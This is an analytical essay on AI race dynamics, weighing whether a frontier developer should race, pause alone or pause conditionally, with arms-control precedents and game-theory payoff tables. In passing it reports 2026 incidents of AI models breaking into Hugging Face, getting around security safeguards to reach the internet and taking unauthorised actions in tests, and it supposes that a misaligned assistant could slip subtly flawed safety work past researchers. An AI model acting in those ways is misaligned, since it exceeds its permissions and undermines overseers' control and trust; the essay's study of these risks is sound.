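Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, which is some evidence that a leading company can hold back. Amodei says no incident forced the decision. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for the later stages of training anyway, in which case it may have given up little by delaying. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term. The delay is encouraging, but Plan C would require a company to spend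 most of its lead paused, with a far more valuable model within reach.

### What researchers could do with the time

The strongest argument for waiting until the last moment is that alignment researchers can learn more from more capable models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and they mostly worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. Amodei thinks models were still too weak to be useful for this research in 2023, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Models on the brink of superintelligence should be even more informative.

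Advanced models could also do much of the alignment research. Alexander suggests that the important question is how much progress 10,000 copies of an advanced model could make on alignment in a "subjective century", meaning that each copy does as much thinking as a person could in a hundred years. That would amount to a million years of research. If Oxbow could fit even a hundredth of this into its three-month pause, it might do more alignment research than all human researchers have done so far.

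But thinking is only part of research. Experiments on large models take chips and time, and people have to check the results. The AI assistants are also a problem because their own alignment is in doubt. A misaligned assistant could produce subtly flawed safety work, and the researchers might trust that work because the assistant was better at the subject than they were. Oxbow could use an older, weaker model that it trusted more, but it would then lose some of the advantage of having waited.

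Alignment research can also make models more capable. For example, a method that helps a model follow complicated instructions more reliably makes it better at nearly everything, including AI research. Some opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. If so, Oxbow would find it hard to spend three months on alignment without moving closer to the threshold it had stopped to avoid.

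Mowshowitz is uncertain whether alignment can succeed under Plan C. He respects the arguments that it is almost hopeless, but thinks it could also be difficult but quite achievable. He also raises the possibility that superintelligence would end in disaster even if its developers had aligned it, in which case Oxbow could complete all five steps and still fail.

### Buterin's objection and Alexander's reply

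Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C for a different reason. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he grants that the plan makes perfect sense to the people carrying it out, but he worries that any faction that believes it is the good side could follow the same steps.

Buterin judges an action by whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way, a principle he learned partly from Alexander's earlier writing. He suggests that in the average human conflict, both sides have good reason to think they are right. If both then try to win outright, they can ruin the world. He blames the change in Alexander's views on a wider shift among people working on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, from building large coalitions to relying on small ones.

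*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply from Alexander, who favours bargaining first for a global pause and then for one among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies might not manage it, but doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He considers war evil but would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs. He votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and doesn't think their candidates should drop out and let the Republicans win.

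In one of Pace's other comparisons, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it managed to stop the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and its own staff are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

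Alexander's examples leave out the danger that worries his critics most, which is that a careful AI company might cause a catastrophe even if it wins the race. Ukraine does not risk killing everyone by winning its war. Pace's examples include this danger, but in them the Mexican government can arrest both groups. No AI company can stop its rivals like that, and Alexander agrees that governments should stop all AI companies if they can. The militia story is therefore good advice for a government, but it doesn't settle what Oxbow should do if no government acts.

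The case for Oxbow racing depends largely on how much safer the outcome would be if it won. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with an example in which things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and only 60% if anyone else does. On these figures, stopping alone looks like the worse choice, although Anthropic would still be taking a one in five chance of disaster. If Anthropic's chance of success were 62%, there would be little case for racing. Buterin's objection matters here because each company would be estimating its own chance of success.

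### How much time alignment needs

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that time would come from slowing the whole industry, not from Anthropic's lead. In November he went further and wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small".

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want AI development to slow down for many years. They do not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans, which they call "nebulous", to speed up safety research with AI. They add that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown they think necessary.

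They differ in part over what alignment still lacks. If it mostly requires care, such as more tests, better monitoring and the willingness to fix any problems found, every extra month should help. If researchers lack a basic understanding of how to control an AI more capable than themselves, a few months of hard work under a deadline could easily produce nothing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the first view without arguing for it, but concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside the economic and social effects. Today's systems are not superintelligent, so this is limited evidence for either side.

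The table shows what share of the necessary time each lead would provide. The AI Futures Project says "many years" without giving an exact number, so the table uses five years.

| Lead | If alignment needs 1 year | If it needs 2 years | If it needs 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Anthropic alone, at most, according to CA23) | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 months (leading American companies over China, Amodei's lower figure) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
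| 12 months (the same, Amodei's higher figure) | 100% | 50% | 20% |

A lead of months therefore helps only if Amodei is roughly right about how much time alignment needs, and even then the leading American companies would probably have to pool their leads. Anthropic's lead alone would provide less than a tenth of the shortest period he mentions. A few weeks could still help if the remaining problem were small and well understood, such as a known fault in a particular model. If the AI Futures Project is right, Oxbow would use up its lead with most of the work undone. It would then have to release an AI it did not trust or let Pell overtake it.

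## The case for one developer stopping first

A lead of a few months may be too short to make AI safe. Oxbow's managers might do more good by stopping early and publicly, while they are still ahead, in the hope that Pell and Sorrel will stop too. Premise 4 is that this would fail because no rival would follow and no government would act. If Premise 4 is wrong, the other three premises matter much less, since they are about what happens if everyone except Oxbow keeps going.

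### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

The name SURA comes from an opponent. Alexander uses it for the view that stopping alone and warning the public is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He attributes three demands to its supporters:

1. AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
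2. Employees who take it seriously should quit those companies, even if they work on alignment or think their employer is morally better than its competitors.
3. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander objects mainly to what this would give up. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause very unlikely and prepared for Plan C, in which careful companies use their joint lead to do safety work. He thinks campaigners were right to put more effort into a global pause after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, but that they have now gone too far. Some newcomers have never heard of Plan C or suspect it is a trick to speed up AI, and some older members treat it as long refuted.

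A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies that are well ahead and have good alignment teams. If those companies stop and their most worried employees leave, Plan C is no longer available. Alexander expects this to raise the chance of a global pause by an "infinitesimal" amount or not at all. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander even thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

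That last claim is plausible for employees. When staff at the leading companies signed the summer's letter about a slowdown, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). If the signatories had all resigned a year earlier, the letter would have carried less weight with their managers.

It is unclear how many people hold the whole SURA position. Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes two well-known supporters of a pause who reject the demand that a country pause alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to declare that they are willing to halt so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. He points out that the United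 States would not pause alone at any of these steps.

Mowshowitz defends a moderate version of SURA. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best outcome, that it probably won't happen, and that much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C. But he thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally, so helping one doesn't usually harm the other. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure, and thinks extreme forms could damage it.

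The effect of leaving may depend on how many people leave. If one respected researcher leaves Oxbow and explains why, legislators may take notice and the remaining managers have a reason to take alignment more seriously, but if the whole alignment team leaves, nobody is left to do alignment work.

Mowshowitz considers it obvious that people who quit a major company and raise the alarm have an effect. The evidence from 2026 is unclear. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same month that the company heads called for a slowdown, but the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter had come first, and any of these could have prompted the calls.

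### Whether it is wrong to build it anyway

Mowshowitz also makes a moral argument, which does not depend on other developers stopping too. He writes that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" not to. He calls building such a thing "deontologically evil". Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results than the alternatives. Mowshowitz does not subscribe to these theories in general, but he thinks the description fits.

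If he is right, Oxbow has to stop even if it is certain that Pell will carry on. The comparison between 18% and 26% does not change this, just as the chance to save five patients with one patient's organs does not permit a doctor to kill that patient.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a more zealous chemist who will make faster progress. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would tell George to take it. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, beyond their responsibility for what they fail to prevent.

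Oxbow's position is worse than George's in one way, because its own model could cause the catastrophe, and most of the people at risk never agreed to that risk. But the stakes are also much higher. If racing lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 8 percentage points, refusing to race could add a very large number of expected deaths. Many people who accept moral rules also accept that the rules can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. Williams himself thought the utilitarian answer was probably right in some cases.

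The argument's force for a particular company depends on how much risk its leaders think they are taking. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at 15% to 25%. Another commenter guesses that he would put it perhaps under 1% if Anthropic built superintelligence first with him in charge. Even 1% is far more than anyone would accept from an airliner. But a manager who believes the lower figure will not think Mowshowitz is describing him, and may sincerely think that the rule applies to his competitors.

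The moral argument gives Oxbow a reason to stop, but it doesn't make anyone safer if Pell ignores it. People who care mainly about the result still need to know whether others would join and what happens if they don't.

### A pause that ends if nobody joins

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks a company can stop first without giving up the race for good. Irving says that Alexander admits, deep into his essay, that he is arguing against a weaker proposal. In Irving's version:

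1. A frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research. It may halt only its frontier training runs, or also its small experiments aimed at better capabilities.
2. The company defines the pause in its own terms, based on its existing teams and projects. It says that it would like to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition.
3. The staff who were making models more capable move to alignment or to products. The company does not simply dismiss them.
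4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

Suppose Oxbow does this on 1 March. It stops every training run its pretraining team had planned, moves two-thirds of that team to alignment and security, and asks the rest to make its current model cheaper to run. It publishes what it has stopped, invites Pell, Sorrel and their governments to talks, and says it will decide on 1 June whether to continue. If Pell joins in April, the two companies can replace the pause on Oxbow's planned runs with a limit that applies to both, such as a cap on computing power. If nobody joins, Oxbow resumes in June with its staff, chips and customers mostly still in place.

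A company that stops first can write its own definition of a frontier training run, which saves a lot of time. Pell and Oxbow organise their research differently, so they could spend months arguing over a shared definition before either of them stopped anything. Oxbow knows which of its own projects matter and can halt them in a day.

But a definition that suits Oxbow may not convince Pell. Oxbow could stop a project that was about to end anyway, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Some readers suspected this of Anthropic's delay in pretraining. The invitation to strengthen the definition is therefore essential to the plan, because Pell has little reason to give up anything until it can see that Oxbow has.

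Pell gains less by refusing to join the pause if Oxbow may resume training. Pell would take first place if Oxbow stopped for good, but if Oxbow will be back in three months, refusing gives Pell only a short advantage before the same dangerous race resumes. Managers at Pell who would prefer a joint pause can make this argument to their board, though those who would prefer to win can reply that Oxbow will soon be training again, so Pell may as well wait.

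Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a pause would be hard to end, even if all AI development stopped, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. The risk should be lower still for one company with investors to satisfy. Oxbow faces a greater risk that some of its best researchers won't want to spend three months on products and will leave to work for Pell.

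Lifland and his colleagues propose a national counterpart to Irving's plan. They recommend an early pause to "signal seriousness to China" before talks on an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to build superintelligence anyway, they would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Unlike SURA's supporters as Alexander describes them, they have a plan for what to do if the race continues.

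### How likely others must be to join

The earlier example can show how much influence Oxbow would need. Racing carries a total risk of 18%, and a lasting pause by Oxbow alone carries 26%. Suppose a joint pause with Pell would carry 8%, because both companies would have time for safety work.

If *p* is the probability that Pell joins, the risk of stopping first is 8*p* + 26(1 − *p*)%. That is lower than 18% only if *p* is more than 8/18, or about 44%, and few managers would expect a competitor to be that likely to join.

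Irving's version is easier to justify because the developer can resume if the pause fails. A failed pause therefore adds only 2 percentage points of risk instead of 8, for a total of 20%, as in the earlier calculation. The risk of stopping first is then 8*p* + 20(1 − *p*) per cent, and the break-even probability falls to 2/12, or about 17%.

The next table also varies the benefit of success, because a joint pause might carry more than an 8% risk if Sorrel kept training or if Oxbow and Pell stopped too briefly to learn much. Each cell gives the lowest probability of Pell joining at which it makes sense for Oxbow to stop first.

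| Total risk if the pause fails | Joint pause carries 8% | Joint pause carries 12% | Joint pause carries 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (Oxbow never resumes) | 44% | 57% | 80% |
| 20% (Oxbow resumes, somewhat behind) | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| 19% (Oxbow resumes after a shorter pause) | 9% | 14% | 33% |

These figures hold only if Pell would never stop while Oxbow kept racing. But a new law or a frightening accident could bring about a joint pause even if Oxbow didn't stop first. If there is a 10% chance of that, racing carries a risk of 17% (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 18%), and the break-even probability for the limited pause rises from 17% to 25%. Oxbow would then have to believe that stopping could raise the chance of a joint pause from 10% to more than 25%.

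The dispute between Alexander and Mowshowitz matters most here. If Alexander is right that stopping alone makes a wider pause less likely, perhaps because a company that has fallen behind has less influence in Washington, then stopping first is never worthwhile on these figures. If a pause makes Oxbow's warnings more believable, stopping first could be worthwhile even though Pell will probably refuse.

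A pause might persuade people whom an essay would not. AI companies have said for years that their products could be dangerous while building them as fast as they could, and a listener could reasonably conclude that they didn't mean it. The warning is harder to dismiss when it comes from a company that gives up its next model. Grace thinks that people in the field exaggerate the danger of involving the public, whom some of them regard as unpredictable. If she is right, the "raise awareness" half of SURA is less risky than its critics fear.

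Anthropic's strategy also fits poorly with premise 4, because Amodei's "race to the top" relies on rivals copying a leader. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's racing encourages the others to race too. If both are right, a leader that stopped racing would at least remove one of the pressures on its rivals. It is less certain that any of them would then stop, because a company would give up much more by pausing than it does by adopting most of the practices that companies have copied so far.

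### Three cases from arms control

Governments have tried being the first to stop in weapons development. On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

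Kennedy's announcement looks a lot like Irving's pause. The United States stopped on its own terms, said it hoped for a treaty, and kept the right to resume if others tested. It also gave up little. Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since finishing a large series of tests at the end of 1962, and both could keep testing underground, as they did for decades.

The announcement probably helped bring about the treaty, but it was not the only cause. The three governments had been negotiating about a test ban since 1958, and in the same speech Kennedy announced that they had already agreed to new talks in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides, and radioactive fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular. France and China did not join the treaty, and China tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere, the following year.

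The Soviet Union had less success. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration refused to join. It argued that it needed tests to keep American weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had completed a series of tests just before stopping. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

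The failed moratorium still weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban, because in 1986 the Soviet authorities let American scientists from outside the government install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. That August the US House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union kept to its halt, but the measure never became law. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and Congress imposed one on the United States a year later. By then the Cold War was over, so the second attempt shows little about how a determined rival would respond.

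In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and limited American research to defence. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

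In that case, Premise 4 would have been wrong that the Soviet Union would not sign a ban, but right that it would not stop its weapons program. Nixon's decision was still reasonable, because his advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States had little to lose by giving them up, even if the Soviet Union cheated.

In all three cases, the country that stopped could do so without serious harm to its interests. The cases are therefore imperfect precedents for a frontier developer, whose main business is training new models. They are better precedents for Irving's limited pause than for a lasting one.

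Detection helps explain the difference between the 1963 test ban and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive material that other countries can detect from far away. A laboratory growing anthrax can look like one making vaccines, and the convention provided for no routine inspections. AI falls between the two, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, while a small team looking for a better training method needs neither. A rival that joined Oxbow's pause could keep its promise on training runs and secretly break it on research.

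The cases also suggest that the pauses that require the least sacrifice may be too short to get a response. Kennedy got his treaty within eight weeks because the governments had already spent five years on the details. Nixon waited more than two years for a convention, and Gorbachev's moratorium lasted 18 months without an American response. Oxbow's three-month lead over Pell may be long enough if Pell can decide by itself. If Oxbow is hoping for a law, it will probably have to resume before the legislature votes or let Pell overtake it.

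### OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026

The closest thing to a test among AI companies came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

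OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Nolan. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

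In several ways this resembles the pause that Irving recommends. OpenAI chose what to stop, put more effort into safety and then resumed. But it stopped to repair its own systems, and it did not offer to extend the pause if other developers joined.

Anthropic did pause some of its work around the same time. At the end of August it disclosed that it had halted its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some of the riskiest kinds were still waiting for a review or better monitoring.

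Anthropic would probably have paused whatever OpenAI did, because it had incidents of its own to deal with. It had disclosed three in July, and the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. Mills and Sabin report that Anthropic paused to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

OpenAI may have had more influence on what Anthropic was willing to say. Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. Once OpenAI, its main competitor, had admitted to a pause, a similar admission from Anthropic was less likely to alarm customers and investors. Nolan writes that the two companies now seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

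Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the letter and hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. That explanation has the same weakness, since both companies had urgent repairs to make.

The rest of the field kept going. By early September, Anthropic was only the second leading developer to reveal a pause. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro. This would count as a failure if OpenAI had been trying to stop the race, but its partial restraint lasted only two weeks, which gave the others very little time to respond, and it made no clear request of them.

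OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down again in the autumn. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Amodei says no incident forced Anthropic to delay pretraining in November. If so, Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's that a company will hold back when it does not have to. But Anthropic knew that OpenAI had also lost time recently, so delaying was less of a competitive risk than if OpenAI had been training at full speed.

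The events show that a short pause need not ruin a frontier developer. After both of its halts, OpenAI still had the highest score on the GDPx test in late November. In the example's terms, the total risk after a failed pause of this kind might be close to 18%, and even a small chance of influencing others would then justify it. But these pauses may have done the developers little harm because they changed so little. If Anthropic's delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only days, as Lifland and his colleagues estimate, its rivals have little reason to be swayed by it.

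Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself after something has gone wrong.

The evidence of influence is better where the step was less demanding. In September, Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed that month, advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may not have caused this, but it had at least shown that a leading company could accept the idea.

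No frontier developer has yet tried what Irving proposes, so Premise 4 is a prediction. It is a fairly safe one if it means that Google, Moonshot and xAI would not all stop because Anthropic did, but much less safe for a single close rival whose leaders say they want to slow down too. Altman has told White House officials that AI development needs pacing, and OpenAI helped draft the employees' letter. If Anthropic halted for three months and asked OpenAI to match it, OpenAI would find a refusal awkward to explain. On the example's figures, the attempt would be worthwhile if Anthropic thought the chance of agreement was only about one in six, or one in four if a joint pause would reduce the risk less because other companies kept training.

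## How a promise to pause if others do would work

A developer that stops first has to gamble on how its rivals will respond. Oxbow could avoid most of that risk by promising to pause only if Pell does too. But the promise is useful only if it gets both companies to stop, which depends on what each would do once it was sure the other had stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has a simple model for each possibility.

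### If each company would still rather race

Suppose each company can either pause or race. In each cell of the table, the first number shows how good the outcome is for Oxbow and the second how good it is for Pell.

| | Pell pauses | Pell races |
|---|---|---|
| Oxbow pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Oxbow races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Pell pauses, Oxbow gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If Pell races, Oxbow gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for Oxbow whatever Pell does, and Pell is in the same position. So both companies race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

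A binding promise changes this, but an ordinary announcement doesn't, because Pell could announce a pause and then race. Suppose each company can sign a contract to pause that takes effect only if the other signs too. If both sign, both pause and get 3. If only one signs, the contract has no effect, so both race and get 1, as they would without it. Neither company can be left pausing alone, so the outcomes with a 0 and a 4 can't occur. Signing can raise Oxbow's result from 1 to 3 and can't lower it.

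If two AI developers, Oxbow and Pell, each promised to pause only after the other had paused, both could keep racing forever without breaking their word. To prevent this, each developer's commitment has to depend on the other signing the contract, and the contract has to set a common date for the pause to start.

Pell might still sign and then train in secret. Let *d* be the probability that Oxbow finds out, and suppose Oxbow then goes back to racing. Pell gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it doesn't, so cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Keeping the promise is worth 3. Pell therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if *d* is at least one in three.

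The required chance of catching Pell is modest because Pell gains only 1 point if it cheats successfully and loses 2 if it is caught. The requirement rises quickly with the payoff from cheating. If racing against a paused rival were worth 10 points instead of 4, Oxbow would need a 78% chance of catching Pell.

Gan (2026) gets a similar figure, 32%, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a more detailed model of two rival countries, though the payoffs are again only illustrative. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Inspections that make cheating not worth the risk may therefore be far too weak to stop a government willing to take it. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

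Inspectors also have to find the cheating in time, which gets harder as a pause goes on. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other. It would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It would take 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret programme would be in time if it started when the pause did, but too late if it started a year later.

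Each country must pay for the inspections, which eventually cost more than the pause is worth to it. In the example, this happens after about 19 months. The agreement could last nearly 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but neither country would sign it if they cost twice as much.

The leading AI companies are more evenly matched than Gan's two countries. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader but keeps it six months behind, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two companies are equal, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so a promise can hold only if a small lead brings little advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly equal. But both are in San Francisco and hire from the same pool of people, some of whom, like Coxon, have worked for both, so either company would probably struggle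 to hide a large project from the other.

### If each company would pause once it trusted the other

The second table describes companies that are more afraid of the race itself.

| | Pell pauses | Pell races |
|---|---|---|
| Oxbow pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Oxbow races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. If Oxbow is sure Pell will pause, it prefers to pause too, because 4 is better than 3. If it is sure Pell will race, it prefers to race, because 2 is better than 0. A joint pause needs no binding promise, since neither company wants to leave it. But a race is also stable, because neither company wants to be the only one to stop.

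Oxbow's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks Pell is to pause. If that probability is *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is at least as good as racing when *p* is two-thirds or more. If each company thinks the other is only 50% likely to pause, both will race, even though each would prefer that both pause.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the usual case for racing assumes, the race could start a war, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. Losing control of such a powerful system would also threaten the country that built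 it. Even if the winner kept control, a handful of people at home would have enormous power over everyone else. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

Fear can still produce a race. In one example, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It builds one anyway because it sees a 20% chance that China will build one otherwise, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If it were confident that China had stopped, it would stop too.

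How confident each side must be that the other will pause depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both pause, 2 if it races while the other pauses, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Each side would then pause if it thought the other was more than about 11% likely to do so.

Katzke and Futerman describe two ways of building confidence. A commitment device changes the payoffs, for example by attaching a penalty to racing. Verification lets each side see whether the other is racing, without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification because they doubt that any penalty could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. A penalty might work better on a company like Oxbow than on a government, because a company has less at stake and courts can enforce its contracts.

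### Which table fits AI developers

The employees who signed the summer's letter wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this the classic prisoner's dilemma. But pausing alone is the worst outcome in both tables, so the employees' statement fits either game. The games differ in what Oxbow would do if Pell had already stopped.

There are serious arguments that a developer would race even if its rivals paused. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recounts a 2019 argument by Amanda Askell and colleagues that even developers who want to benefit everyone face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs more than irresponsible development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about countries. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its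 rival's. A country can then make itself more secure by racing even if its rival has paused, so both race and cut any safety work that slows them down.

That result follows almost directly from the formula, which leaves out the chance that a country's own AI causes a catastrophe. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a future one. That is harder to accept now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

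*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries for which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control. The result depends mainly on how bad each country thinks that catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If it seems bad enough, both countries pause whatever the other does. If it seems less bad, they may be in an assurance game, or in a race that neither has reason to leave, and sometimes the leader pauses while the follower carries on. An unavoidable race is most likely when the countries are nearly level, because skipping a few safety precautions can then decide who wins. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. The implications for Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore mixed, because they are close rivals, which makes a race more likely, but would lose much less by coming second than a country might,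 which makes a pause easier.

In the earlier example of Oxbow and Pell, the total risk of catastrophe is 8% if both pause, about 10% if Oxbow races while Pell pauses, 18% if both race and 26% if Oxbow pauses alone. If Oxbow cared only about avoiding a catastrophe, it would rank the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. This is the ranking in an assurance game, and Oxbow should pause if it thinks Pell is at least 80% likely to do the same.

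But the joint pause is only 2 percentage points safer than racing alone. If Oxbow would accept that much extra risk to win the market, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. So Oxbow has to believe that its own racing would be dangerous even if Pell paused, as well as agree that developers share a danger. A company that thinks of itself as the careful one will find that hard to believe about its own racing.

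Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says the company expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, as a player in the assurance game would. The essay also calls the incentive to cheat quietly "enormous" because whoever continued could inherit the lead, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Both games could describe the same company if its managers want a joint pause and its investors want it to win.

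One company that would gain by racing while the other paused is enough to cause a race. If Oxbow knows that Pell would race during a pause, Oxbow will race too. It is therefore safer to design the promise as if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. If they turn out to be in an assurance game, they will have spent more on inspections than they needed to deter cheating, but the inspections will have given them a reason to trust each other.

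### What the promise has to specify

A company can't be held to a vague promise. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Together with the membership and the work to be stopped, that makes five things to settle:

1. Who must join. The promise can name companies, but a list goes out of date when a new company catches up. It can instead set a test, such as having trained a model within six months of the frontier.
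2. What stops. If the promise covers only large training runs, for example, somebody has to define "large".
3. What starts it. This could be the last necessary signature, or a danger sign that the parties have agreed on in advance.
4. Who judges. Someone has to decide whether the others have really joined, and later whether anyone has cheated.
5. How long it lasts and how it ends. It could expire on a fixed date or continue until models pass a safety test. The parties also need to know what they may do if one of them leaves.

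In the imagined debate on Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause wants the United States and China to agree on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it. The green lines are methods of controlling AI that the countries would need to see before resuming development. Having a red line means the countries can sign before either believes a pause is necessary, and the green lines make signing less like giving up the technology for good.

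Oxbow might promise that if Pell and Sorrel sign the same text by 1 February, all three companies will stop, on 1 March, every training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power. The pause would last six months, and an auditor that all three have accepted could inspect their data centres. If the auditor found a breach and the offender didn't correct it within 14 days, the others could resume training.

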